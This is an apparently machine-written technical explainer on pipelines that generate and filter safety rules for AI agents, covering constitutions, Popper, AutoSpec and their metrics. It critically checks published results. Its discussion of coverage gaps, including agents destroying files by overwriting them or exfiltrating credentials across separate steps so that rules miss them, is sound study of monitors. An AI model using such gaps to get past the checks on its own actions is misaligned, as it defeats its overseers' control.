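# Pipelines that generate and filter safety rules for AI systems, and where they fail

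## How a generate-then-filter pipeline produces safety rules

A safety rule for an AI system is a written statement of something the system must or must not do, together with a means of applying it. Such rules matter most for agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or steering a robot. Experts often write these rules by hand. A generate-then-filter pipeline automates part of that work. A generator proposes many candidate rules, then a checker tests them and discards most of them, and the rest become the rule set.

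Some rules are close to program code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer the agent is about to make, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is a pause for the user to confirm. These checks consist of predicates, yes-or-no properties of an event that a short program can compute. Other rules are sentences in ordinary language, such as "choose the less harmful answer", and a list of them is called a constitution.

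### Constitutions

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method of the same name, which replaces human labels for harm with about ten written principles. The standard method at the time trained a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and typically needed tens of thousands of those choices. In the first phase of constitutional AI, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticises its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites the answer. After several rounds of this, the researchers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These picks train a scoring model, whose scores steer further training. The researchers still used human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones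 trained on human labels for harm.

The researchers say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way". A pipeline that generates and tests principles replaces that ad hoc choice with a procedure.

Constitutions are now used for judging as well as training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The filters were trained on examples that another model generated to match a constitution. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), each category of harm has its own constitution, and a model reads the whole constitution for every conversation it labels. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long.

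It is less clear how detailed the principles need to be. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the largest dialogue models became harmless assistants when their only principle was, roughly, to do what is best for humanity, though longer lists still gave finer control over particular harms. Anthropic, the company where constitutional AI began, has since moved away from lists of standalone principles. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its values, because Anthropic argues that specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. The company keeps a few fixed rules for the highest stakes and acknowledges that such rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. Ease of testing matters for a pipeline because its checker can only filter candidates it can test.

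### The stages, with one rule followed through them

A full pipeline has six stages: evidence, generator, checker, assembly, executor and evaluator. The following example is adapted from *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and uses invented numbers. In it, a coding agent works under a single rule, "block all deletions".

The evidence consists of ten recorded sessions that a person has labelled safe or unsafe. In four unsafe sessions the agent destroyed files that the user needed, three times with an ordinary delete command and once with `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that removes a whole folder. In three safe sessions the agent deleted temporary files, and in the other three it deleted nothing. Despite the rule's name, its predicate recognises only ordinary delete commands. The rule therefore raises three false alarms, on the safe sessions where the agent deleted temporary files,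 and has one miss, on the unsafe session where the agent used `shutil.rmtree`.

The generator takes these mistakes and proposes repairs: exempt temporary files, apply the rule only in system folders, exempt small files, or add a clause against `shutil.rmtree`. In Ma and colleagues' system, a logic program generates the candidate predicates for such repairs. In other pipelines, a language model writes the candidates. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model two answers, tell it which one an annotator preferred, and ask it for principles that would explain the choice.

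The checker then runs each candidate over the ten sessions. The exemption for temporary files removes all three false alarms without adding any misses. Restricting the rule to system folders also removes them, but it misses two of the three ordinary harmful deletions, which took place outside system folders, so the checker discards that candidate. The clause against `shutil.rmtree` catches the remaining unsafe session.

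Assembly joins the survivors into a set. Ma and colleagues count a session as unsafe if any rule fires on any event in it, so an extra rule can add catches and false alarms but never take one away. The finished set blocks ordinary deletions unless the target is a temporary file, and it blocks every use of `shutil.rmtree`. The exemption does not carry over to the second clause. An agent that clears out a temporary folder with `shutil.rmtree` would set off a false alarm, and nothing in the ten sessions would reveal it. (The formula that Ma and colleagues print for their own version has the same feature.)

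An executor applies the rule set to new cases. For predicate rules, the executor is a program that always gives the same answer for the same case. For a constitution, it is usually a language model, and Findeis and colleagues note that the model has room for interpretation because the principles may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

The evaluator measures how good the finished set of rules is. It should use held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to propose or select the rules. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues generated their principles from 65 pairs of answers and tested them on 65 others.

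### Why people build rules this way

Proposing and testing candidate rules takes little time or computing power. In one experiment, the system of Ma and colleagues went through 319 candidates in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Experts are slower, and Ma and colleagues point out that their rules go out of date as developers keep changing an agent's model, tools and prompts. Some hazards also come from combinations of actions that are hard to list in advance. For example, reading a password file and calling an outside service may each be harmless, but calling the service after reading the file can be data theft.

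The other attraction is that people can inspect the result. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a constitution as something that people can read, cite and argue with. Nobody can do that with tens of thousands of preference labels, as Bai and colleagues observed of the older method. In a study by Ma and colleagues, ten practitioners rated the system's symbolic rules 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification, against 2.73 for a language-model classifier given the same labelled data. This is modest evidence. The participants saw the correct label next to each explanation, so the study measured how easily people can follow and edit a rule, not whether they would notice a bad one, which matters more for safety.

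### Three settings and many kinds of checker

Researchers have built these pipelines in three settings. In the symbolic setting, a logic program searches for combinations of predicates that separate good examples from bad ones. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) presents Popper, a general-purpose system of this kind. In the language-model setting, a model writes principles in plain language, based on human preferences or descriptions of possible failures. In the third setting, the pipeline generates rules from observed failures, which come either from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find inputs that make it misbehave) or from incidents in operation. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a framework in which an agent drafts a new blocking rule after each incident.

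The checkers differ more than the generators do. Popper uses an exact logical test, which a candidate passes only if it accounts for every positive example and no negative one. Ma and colleagues use a score, so a candidate that still makes some errors can pass if it improves on the current rules. Findeis and colleagues have a language model apply each principle to the recorded pairs, compare the results with the annotators' choices, and drop the principles that do not help. The least exact check is a language model's opinion of whether a candidate looks right. Any of these checkers can wrongly accept a bad rule. An exact test does so when the examples are mislabelled or too few, while a language model's opinion can be wrong even when the examples are perfect.

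### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluations of rule sets often report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the rules flag. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average that stays low if either one is low. The rule "Block all deletions" flags six of the ten sessions, and three of those are unsafe, so its precision is 3/6. There are four unsafe sessions in total, so its recall is 3/4.

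| Rule set | Unsafe sessions caught | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block all deletions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Block deletions in system folders only | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Block deletions except of temporary files | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| The same, and block `shutil.rmtree` | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

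Safety rules can have high precision but much lower recall. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for household robots, and the rules had a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Almost every alarm was justified, but the rules missed about three in ten hazards. This gap isn't visible in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number and is 0.81 here.

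F1 also gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, though few people would weigh them equally when a miss means a wiped disk. Precision also depends on the proportion of unsafe sessions. A rule that catches every unsafe session and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones has a precision of 0.98 on a test set that is half unsafe. If one session in a thousand is unsafe, as might be true in ordinary use, its precision falls to about 0.05, and users have to dismiss about 20 false alarms for each real one.

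### Three ways to get a misleading rule set

A coverage gap is a kind of unsafe behaviour that no surviving rule addresses. For example, the coding agent could destroy a file by overwriting it with blank text. None of the rules above would apply, because overwriting is not deletion.

Evaluator leakage occurs when the evaluator is not independent of the generator or checker, and this makes the rules look better than they are. If one language model proposes the rules, writes the test sessions and grades the outcome, a hazard that the model does not detect will be missing from the rules, the tests and the grading.

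A selection effect is a systematic difference between the rules that pass the check and good rules, caused by how the checker selects. Suppose the three temporary files happened to be small and the destroyed files large. Then "exempt small files" passes the check as easily as "exempt temporary files". The more candidate rules a generator proposes, the more will pass by this kind of coincidence.

### What a sample can miss

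If a hazard occurs in a fraction q of all cases, a random case lacks it with probability 1 − q, and n independent cases all lack it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a hazard that occurs in one session in twenty, the chance that ten sessions all lack it is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. For a hazard that occurs in 1 percent of cases, the chance that a hundred cases all lack it is 37 percent, and it takes 299 cases to bring that chance below 5 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number of test prompts for keeping false certification under 5 percent at that rate of harm.

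The formula applies to both the generator's starting evidence and the evaluator's test set. It matters most when a system is widely used, because, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes, a deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluation contained. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a 1,000-query test, but it will happen about 100 times in a million queries.

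Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives a limit on what a clean test can establish. If n trials show no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero, but only for samples of more than 30. The bound is 1 percent after 300 clean trials and, by the exact formula, 26 percent after 10.

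The bound is of little use for rare harms. Kaur considers a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known test set called AdvBench. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to produce that result as one that does harm once in 2,000, so the result barely helps to tell the two models apart.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will encounter in use. Fifty rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent case than to fifty. The rule of three also requires cases that were not used to choose the rules. The last rule set in the table makes no errors on its ten sessions because the checker selected repairs until no errors remained, so even the 26 percent bound does not apply to it.

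## Popper: inducing logical rules with an exact test

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning in which examples, background facts and learned rules are all logical statements. A user supplies background knowledge B, a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples. The task is to find a hypothesis H, a set of one or more rules, such that B and H together entail (logically imply) every positive example and no negative one. For a safety rule, B would describe what happened in each recorded session, the positive examples would be the unsafe sessions and the negative examples would be the safe ones. A hypothesis that meets the condition has no misses or false alarms on those sessions.

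Popper, Cropper and Morel's system, is a good first case because its checker is as strict as possible, so any remaining failures are not due to a lax test. Cropper and Morel tried it on games, robots and lists, not on hazards, but other researchers now use its rules to constrain AI systems. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to build a table of rules for checking a language model's reasoning steps as it runs, and *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses it to derive rules that constrain a robot's planning.

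### Generate, test and constrain

Popper's generator is an answer set program, a list of constraints with a solver that finds combinations violating none of them. The user declares which predicates a rule may contain and limits the number of rules, conditions and variables. The solver then proposes hypotheses in order of size, which is the number of literals (conclusions and conditions) they contain. The checker tests each hypothesis on every example using Prolog, a logic programming language. When a hypothesis fails, Popper adds constraints that stop the solver from proposing others bound to fail in the same way.

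This works because adding a condition to a rule can only shrink the set of cases it covers, while dropping a condition or adding another rule can only enlarge it. If a hypothesis covers a negative example, all its generalisations cover that example too, so Popper removes them. If it misses a positive example, all its specialisations miss that example too, so Popper removes those. Many hypotheses fail in both ways, and Popper then removes both their generalisations and their specialisations.

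Popper also adds a constraint when a hypothesis covers no positive example. Such a hypothesis contributes nothing to a larger one whose rules do not call on each other, so Popper removes the larger hypotheses of this kind that contain it. This can discard hypotheses that fit the examples, but never the smallest hypothesis that fits them.

### A toy safety rule

Suppose a person has labelled six sessions of a coding agent, and the vocabulary has three predicates: the agent read a secret, sent data to an outside service, or deleted a backup.

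| Session | `reads_secret` | `sends_out` | `deletes_backup` | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | unsafe |
| 2 | no | no | yes | unsafe |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | unsafe |
| 4 | yes | no | no | safe |
| 5 | no | yes | no | safe |
| 6 | no | no | no | safe |

A hypothesis may have one or two rules. Three predicates give seven possible rules and nine pairs of these rules in which neither makes the other redundant, so there are 16 hypotheses.

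The solver might begin with `unsafe(S) :- reads_secret(S)`, where `:-` means "if". This rule covers session 4, which is safe, so Popper removes the three pairs that contain it. The rule also misses sessions 2 and 3, so Popper removes the four hypotheses in which every rule requires `reads_secret` along with something else. Including the candidate itself, this test removes eight hypotheses. The table counts only hypotheses that earlier tests had not already removed.

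| Condition tested | Wrongly covers | Misses | Generalisations removed | Specialisations removed | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reads_secret` | 4 | 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| `sends_out` | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| `deletes_backup` | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining hypothesis flags a session if the agent deleted a backup, or if it both read a secret and sent data out. It passes the fourth test.

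*Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (Morel and Cropper, 2021) describes a later version of Popper that can rule out more hypotheses after each failure by identifying the condition responsible. For example, a rule that requires both `reads_secret` and `deletes_backup` misses session 1 only because the agent deleted no backup there. The original system would remove only the specialisations of that rule, while the later version would remove every hypothesis whose rules all require `deletes_backup`.

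### How much the constraints help

Cropper and Morel compared Popper with a version called Enumerate, which remembers only the individual hypotheses that have failed. Their first task was a game that a player wins by pressing the right buttons. The winning combination had one to ten buttons, out of either 20 or 200. Each system had 200 winning and 200 losing examples and one minute to find the rule. With 200 buttons there are roughly 10^16 possible rules. Popper found the ten-button rule in both versions of the game. Enumerate found rules of at most three buttons out of 20, and one out of 200.

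In the robot task, the system had to use 20 positive and 20 negative pairs of start and end positions to work out a general strategy for reaching the top row of a grid. The grids ranged from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100. Popper was the most accurate system tested and on average about 40 times as fast as Enumerate. Larger grids did not slow it down, because the number of possible hypotheses depends on the vocabulary and the size limits, not on the number of positions.

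The hardest tasks were to learn ten small programs that operate on lists, such as one that drops a list's last element. Most need a recursive rule, one that refers to itself. Each system had five minutes to learn from ten positive and ten negative examples, and the researchers tested the results on 2,000 new examples. Popper scored between 98 and 100 percent on every task, while Enumerate ran out of time on six. Both systems learned to recognise lists of even numbers, but Popper took 4 seconds and Enumerate took 159.

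These are strong results for the search method, but they are weaker evidence about learning from real records, because the labels contained no errors and the researchers had supplied predicates that could express the answers.

### What the exact test guarantees

Cropper and Morel prove that if any hypothesis within the declared vocabulary and size limits fits all the examples, Popper returns one that fits and is as small as possible. This holds because Popper returns only hypotheses that pass the test, its constraints never remove the smallest fitting hypothesis, and it searches a finite space in order of size. The proof assumes that every hypothesis finishes running, but in practice Popper cuts off slow ones and counts them as failures.

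The guarantee covers only the given examples. On the task of recognising lists whose first three elements are identical, Popper's programs fitted all 20 training examples but misclassified about 1 percent of the test lists.

The gap can be much larger if the examples are one-sided. The toy example might lack its three safe sessions, for instance, if an organisation kept records only of incidents. The correct pair of rules has five literals, but without those sessions two four-literal hypotheses also fit. One flags every session that reads a secret or deletes a backup, and the other flags every session that sends data out or deletes a backup. Popper would return one of these shorter hypotheses, and its guarantee would still hold.

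*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example. The researchers replaced Popper's generator with a language model and kept Prolog as the checker. With each of three models, the system solved all 30 tasks from Popper's own benchmark collection. It needed fewer than two rounds on average, compared with Popper's 6.8, but took at least four times as long. One task, about what pointers in a computer program can refer to, had no negative examples. On that task, a model found a correct set of rules, then "simplified" one of them into an incorrect rule, and the checker accepted it. Popper's own answer to the task relied on coincidences in the background facts and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs. The checker accepted the rules from both of these very different generators because no example contradicted them.

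### One wrong label

An exact test treats every label as true. Suppose the labeller of the toy sessions had marked session 3 as safe by mistake. When Popper tests `deletes_backup`, the rule now appears to raise a false alarm, so Popper removes the rule's generalisations, including the correct pair of rules. No hypothesis is left, so Popper returns nothing.

A mistake about session 2 is worse, because Popper then accepts a wrong hypothesis and the user sees no sign of a problem. The correct pair is again eliminated, but another hypothesis passes the exact test: flag a session if the agent sends data out and also either reads a secret or deletes a backup. This hypothesis lets an agent delete backups as long as it sends nothing out.

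One option is to prune more cautiously. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2022) does this with Noisy Popper, a version that compares hypotheses by accuracy. A generalisation can improve on a hypothesis only by covering positive examples that the hypothesis misses. If another hypothesis already classifies more examples correctly by a margin greater than the number missed, Noisy Popper can safely remove the generalisations. The same reasoning applies to specialisations, which can improve on a hypothesis only by removing its false positives.

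Wahlig tested the method on a classic puzzle, distinguishing eastbound trains from westbound ones, with 100 training examples. When 5 percent of the labels were wrong, the original Popper found no fitting rule and scored 50 percent, no better than chance. Noisy Popper scored 100 percent with up to 20 percent of the labels wrong.

That comparison favors Noisy Popper, as Wahlig acknowledges, because the original Popper returns nothing unless the fit is perfect. Wahlig therefore also tested a version of the original that returns the best hypothesis it has seen. On the trains, this version was still less accurate than Noisy Popper whenever there were wrong labels. On nine list tasks with 20 percent of labels wrong, however, it came within four percentage points of Noisy Popper on eight and scored 86 percent to Noisy Popper's 100 on the other. Noisy Popper was also slower, taking up to about 20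 times as long on the trains.

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, give up the requirement of a perfect fit altogether. Their system, MaxSynth, looks for the hypothesis with the lowest cost, where

cost = number of literals + misses + false alarms.

This is a form of the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest combined description of a rule and its exceptions. Popper's original constraints are no longer safe under this measure, because a rule with one false alarm may have a generalisation with a shorter combined description. Hocquette and colleagues prove weaker constraints that are safe. For example, a specialisation covers no more positive examples than the original hypothesis, so if it has more literals than the original covers positive examples, it adds more to the combined description than it removes. The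 system works with about 30 percent noise. Popper itself now selects hypotheses by description length, according to *HyDI* (2026), which applies Popper to a database of chemical compounds.

The noise-tolerant method can reject correct safety rules, as the toy example shows. The correct pair of rules has five literals and makes no errors, for a total of 5. An empty rule set has no literals and misses three unsafe sessions, for a total of 3, and no other hypothesis has a lower total. The method would therefore return no rules for these six sessions. More data would fix that for common hazards, but a three-literal rule still has to catch more than three unsafe sessions that nothing else catches before adding it lowers the total. The method treats a rare hazard with two recorded cases the same way as two labelling errors.

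Hocquette and colleagues note that the three terms can be weighted differently, so a user could weight misses more heavily than false alarms. This would help preserve rules that guard against rare hazards, but it would also encourage the system to write rules for safe sessions mislabelled as unsafe. The method in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) instead lets users state in advance how much noise they expect. Either way, someone has to judge how far to trust the labels, which can't be determined from the examples alone.

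### A missing concept

Popper can only combine the predicates it is given. Without `sends_out`, sessions 1 and 4 of the toy example would look identical, because both would show only that the agent read a secret. One is unsafe and the other is safe, so no hypothesis could fit both, and Popper would return nothing. That empty result is a useful warning, but it appears only because the sample contains such a pair. If no recorded session contains a particular hazard, such as overwriting a file with blank text, Popper gives no warning of the coverage gap.

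The original Popper also lacks negation, so it cannot express "the agent deleted a file that was not temporary" unless the user supplies a predicate for non-temporary files. Safety rules often include exemptions like this one for temporary files.

Predicate invention lets a system define new predicates when its given vocabulary is too small. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) extends Popper to do this while it searches. Given only "mother" and "father", a system without invention needs four rules to define "grandparent", one for each combination. With invention, it can define a predicate equivalent to "parent", and then needs only one rule for "grandparent" itself.

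The benefit can be large. One experiment required moving a robot a fixed number of steps to the right. Popper must list every step in a single rule, whereas the extended system, Poppi, can define a four-step move and use it four times. For 16 steps, this takes 10 literals instead of 17, and the saving grows with the distance. When invention didn't help, as on the list tasks, it slowed the search by adding hypotheses to consider. Cropper and Morel put the slowdown at less than double. That holds for the slower tasks in their table (25 seconds with invention against 16 without for computing a list's length) but not for the quickest (0.7 seconds against 0.2 for testing membership).

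An invented predicate is a new combination of existing ones. It can make a rule shorter or easier to find, but it cannot distinguish two sessions that have identical descriptions. In the toy example, invented predicates could not replace `sends_out` if it were missing. Someone has to notice that outgoing data matters and write a program that records it.

Using a language model as the generator gives the rules a somewhat wider vocabulary. In experiments by Benterki and colleagues, the models used operations that nobody had declared, including a test for whether two things are different. On one puzzle, this cut the search from Popper's 26 rounds to 4. But these operations were already built into Prolog, so the models had found new ways to use the recorded facts about what happened, without adding any.

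## AutoSpec: revising an agent's safety rules from labelled traces

An organisation that already runs an agent usually has some safety rules, and Ma and colleagues designed AutoSpec to revise them. Unlike Popper, which starts with no rules, AutoSpec takes an expert's rules, finds where they conflict with people's labels on recorded sessions (called traces), and edits the rules to reduce the conflicts. The labels can come from ordinary use, such as when a user approves or rejects an action the agent has submitted for confirmation. AutoSpec's checker uses a score instead of Popper's exact test.

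### The rules an expert starts with

AutoSpec edits rules written in AgentSpec, a language Wang and colleagues designed. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. The check is a list of predicates, some of them negated, that must all be true. If they are, the enforcement stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action or makes the language model reconsider its plan. For example, when a household robot is about to pour, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot if it isn't. Wang and colleagues credit this rule alone with preventing 96 of the 250 hazards in their robot tests.

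Even careful handwritten rules can be too broad. When Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected these and let 58 through as harmless.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The method behind AutoSpec comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) describes counterexample-guided inductive synthesis as a loop with two alternating phases. In the synthesis phase, the system proposes a program that fits every example collected so far. In the verification phase, it searches, often using a logic solver, for a counterexample, which is an input on which the program breaks its specification. Later proposals must handle that input correctly. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

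AutoSpec's verifier runs the rules over the labelled traces and compares the results with the labels, so a "verified" rule set is one that scored better on those traces. A program is guaranteed to be correct on every possible input if its specification covers them all and the verifier can check them all, but AutoSpec has no such specification. A new rule set can also pass while still getting some earlier counterexamples wrong. In practice, the system is a hill climber that makes the best edit it can find and repeats until no edit helps.

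### One round of revision

AutoSpec begins each round by running the current rules on the labelled traces. It collects the misses, where the rules are too narrow, and the false alarms, where they are too broad.

AutoSpec then calls ILASP, an inductive logic programming system like Popper, to choose which predicates to use in a repair. According to *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022), ILASP returns the hypothesis with the lowest cost among those that fit its examples. In AutoSpec, the positive examples are the unsafe traces that the rules missed, and the negative examples are the safe traces that they wrongly flagged. AutoSpec leaves out the traces that the rules already classify correctly, which keeps the task small. It treats the predicates in ILASP's hypothesis as candidates and uses four operators to turn them into edits, rather than copying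 the hypothesis into the rule set.

| Operator | Edit | Effect on what the rules flag |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Add a condition to a rule | Same or less |
| AddException | Add a negated condition to a rule | Same or less |
| Relax | Drop a condition from a rule | Same or more |
| AddDisjunct | Add a new rule to the set | Same or more |

A candidate can combine several edits, because fixing a miss often creates false alarms that another edit has to remove. AutoSpec runs every candidate on all the labelled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1. It breaks ties by higher precision, then by fewer unresolved mistakes, then by fewer rules. The loop stops when no candidate improves the score, when the score reaches a target, or after a fixed number of rounds.

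This scoring has consequences for safety. If C is the number of unsafe traces caught, A the number of false alarms and U the total number of unsafe traces, then

F1 = 2C / (C + A + U).

An exception therefore raises F1 whenever unsafe traces make up less than F1/2 of the traces it stops flagging. At an F1 of 0.8, an exception that lets one more unsafe trace through improves the score if it also removes two false alarms. Simplicity has little effect because it only breaks ties that remain after three other criteria. AutoSpec will add a rule for a single missed trace as long as F1 goes up, whereas MaxSynth penalizes every literal and so may not produce a rule for a rare hazard.

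### The network-call example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with ten unsafe traces and 15 safe ones. The starting rule flags any network call.

In the first round, AutoSpec finds nine safe scripts that the rule flags as unsafe. All nine run a package manager, a tool that downloads software libraries, so AutoSpec adds the predicate `is_pkg_mgr` as an exception, and precision rises to 0.75. In the second round, it finds an unsafe script that the rule misses because the script sends stolen credentials out through a separate process, so the predicate `net_call` is never true. ILASP suggests `rd_cred` (the script reads credentials) and `ext_host` (it contacts an outside host), and AutoSpec adds a new rule that requires both.

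The other figures below follow from that precision and the single miss, assuming that the new rule adds no false alarms.

| Rule set | Unsafe traces caught | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any network call | 9 | 1 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| The same, except package managers | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The same, plus the credentials rule | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

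Ma and colleagues say the rules have converged at this point, but by this count the rules still flag three of the 15 safe traces.

Some details of the second round don't fit the method as described. Ma and colleagues list which predicates hold on the missed script and on two false alarms. Either reading credentials or contacting an outside host is enough on its own to separate the script from the false alarms. A solver that minimizes the number of predicates would therefore return one of them, not both. In addition, the two false alarms are package-manager scripts, which the first round had already exempted.

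A bigger problem is that the missed script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the outside host at another. An AutoSpec rule fires only if all its conditions hold on the same event, so the new rule would not catch the script it was written for. Ma and colleagues point out elsewhere that a predicate can depend on earlier events. A predicate for "has read credentials earlier in this session" would solve the problem, but, as with Popper, a person has to write it. The experiments on code provide little evidence about this kind of hazard, because the code traces average only 1.4 events.

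### Data, baselines and headline results

The code dataset has 191 traces. The 91 unsafe traces come from RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky programming tasks in 25 categories, with up to four traces from each. The other 100 are safe and were generated with GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI. The robot dataset has 100 traces of simulated household robots doing tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, and 52 of these traces are unsafe. Each domain has its own library of 16 to 24 predicates.

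Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the expert's unrevised AgentSpec rules and with a language-model classifier that saw five safe and five unsafe examples. They also tested a random search over edits and a version of AutoSpec that ranks predicates by how many traces they cover instead of using ILASP. The last column of this table, which is not from their paper, gives the number of unsafe traces implied by each row's error counts and percentages.

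| Domain and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses | Implied unsafe traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 | 38 |
| Code: language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 | 38 |
| Code: without ILASP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 38 |
| Code: random search | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 32 | 1 | 38 |
| Code: AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 | 48 |
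| Robots: expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 | 52 |
| Robots: language-model classifier | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 | 52 |
| Robots: without ILASP | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 | 52 |
| Robots: random search | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 | 52 |
| Robots: AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 | 52 |

On code, the expert rules flagged almost everything unsafe along with many safe traces, while on robots they raised no false alarms but missed two thirds of the hazards. Wang and colleagues, however, reported that their handwritten rules stopped every hazardous task in their own test on SafeAgentBench. Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues counted hazardous tasks that the robot completed, whereas Ma and colleagues labelled a trace unsafe if, for example, the robot approached a danger zone without precautions. Part of AutoSpec's gain on robots may therefore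 come from fitting the rules to a new definition of "unsafe". The predicates suit that definition well, since they include `near_danger_zone`, `handling_fragile_object` and `carrying_liquid`, and the labelling criteria also mention danger zones, fragile objects and liquids.

The ablation, in which Ma and colleagues removed one component at a time, suggests that ILASP matters most. Without it, F1 on code fell from 0.98 to 0.20, which is the source of their claim that ILASP gives up to 4.8 times the F1. This comparison is flattering because both runs started from a rule that flagged nothing. In the table above, where the systems start from the expert's rules, including ILASP multiplies AutoSpec's F1 by about 2 on code and 1.4 on robots. Allowing only one edit at a time reduced F1 on code to 0.72. Removing the step that writes new rules for leftover misses barely changed F1 (0.97), but increased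 the number of candidates the search had to test from 319 to 677.

The ten practitioners who rated AutoSpec's rules as easier to modify than the classifier also preferred them in 101 of 120 comparisons, with the other 19 tied. They rated their trust in the rules at 4.80 out of 5, and in the classifier at 2.77. The study didn't include the expert's original rules, which have the same form as AutoSpec's. It is therefore evidence that practitioners like symbolic rules, but it doesn't show whether AutoSpec's edits make an expert's rules easier to understand or more trustworthy.

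### Which traces produced the headline scores?

Ma and colleagues say that the headline scores come from held-out data. The numbers are hard to reconcile with this.

On the robot traces, the expert rules had a recall of 0.327, so the 35 unsafe traces they missed were 67.3 percent of those in the test. The test therefore had 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe trace in the dataset. If the test set contained all of them, a separate set for revising the rules would have contained none, and AutoSpec would have had no misses to learn from. The scores also match a different experiment, in which Ma and colleagues tracked F1 on the same traces that AutoSpec was learning from. In that experiment, F1 on robots rose from 0.493 to 0.933, the same figures the table gives for the expert rules and AutoSpec.

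On code, the results for all four baselines imply 38 unsafe traces. AutoSpec is listed with no misses, two false alarms and a precision of 0.960, which would mean it caught 48 unsafe traces (48/50 = 0.96). If there were only 38, two false alarms would give a precision of 0.950 and one would give 0.974, so no number of false alarms would give 0.960. Unless there is a misprint, AutoSpec and the baselines therefore seem to have been tested on different sets of traces. AutoSpec's F1 of 0.980 again matches its result on the traces used for learning.

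The results for the version without ILASP are similarly puzzling. It did worse on code than the expert rules it started from, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They report a recall of 0.316 on the learning traces, but the supposedly held-out table also gives 0.316, so the figures show no drop between the two sets.

The rules may still be good, but this arithmetic leaves it unclear which traces the researchers tested them on. Until that is known, 0.98 and 0.93 are not reliable estimates of how the rules would do on new cases.

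### Results on unseen tasks

A separate experiment gives better evidence. Ma and colleagues randomly split each dataset, ran AutoSpec on 70 percent of the tasks, and tested the resulting rules on the other 30 percent. F1 on the unseen tasks was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, compared with 0.973 and 0.889 on the tasks used for learning.

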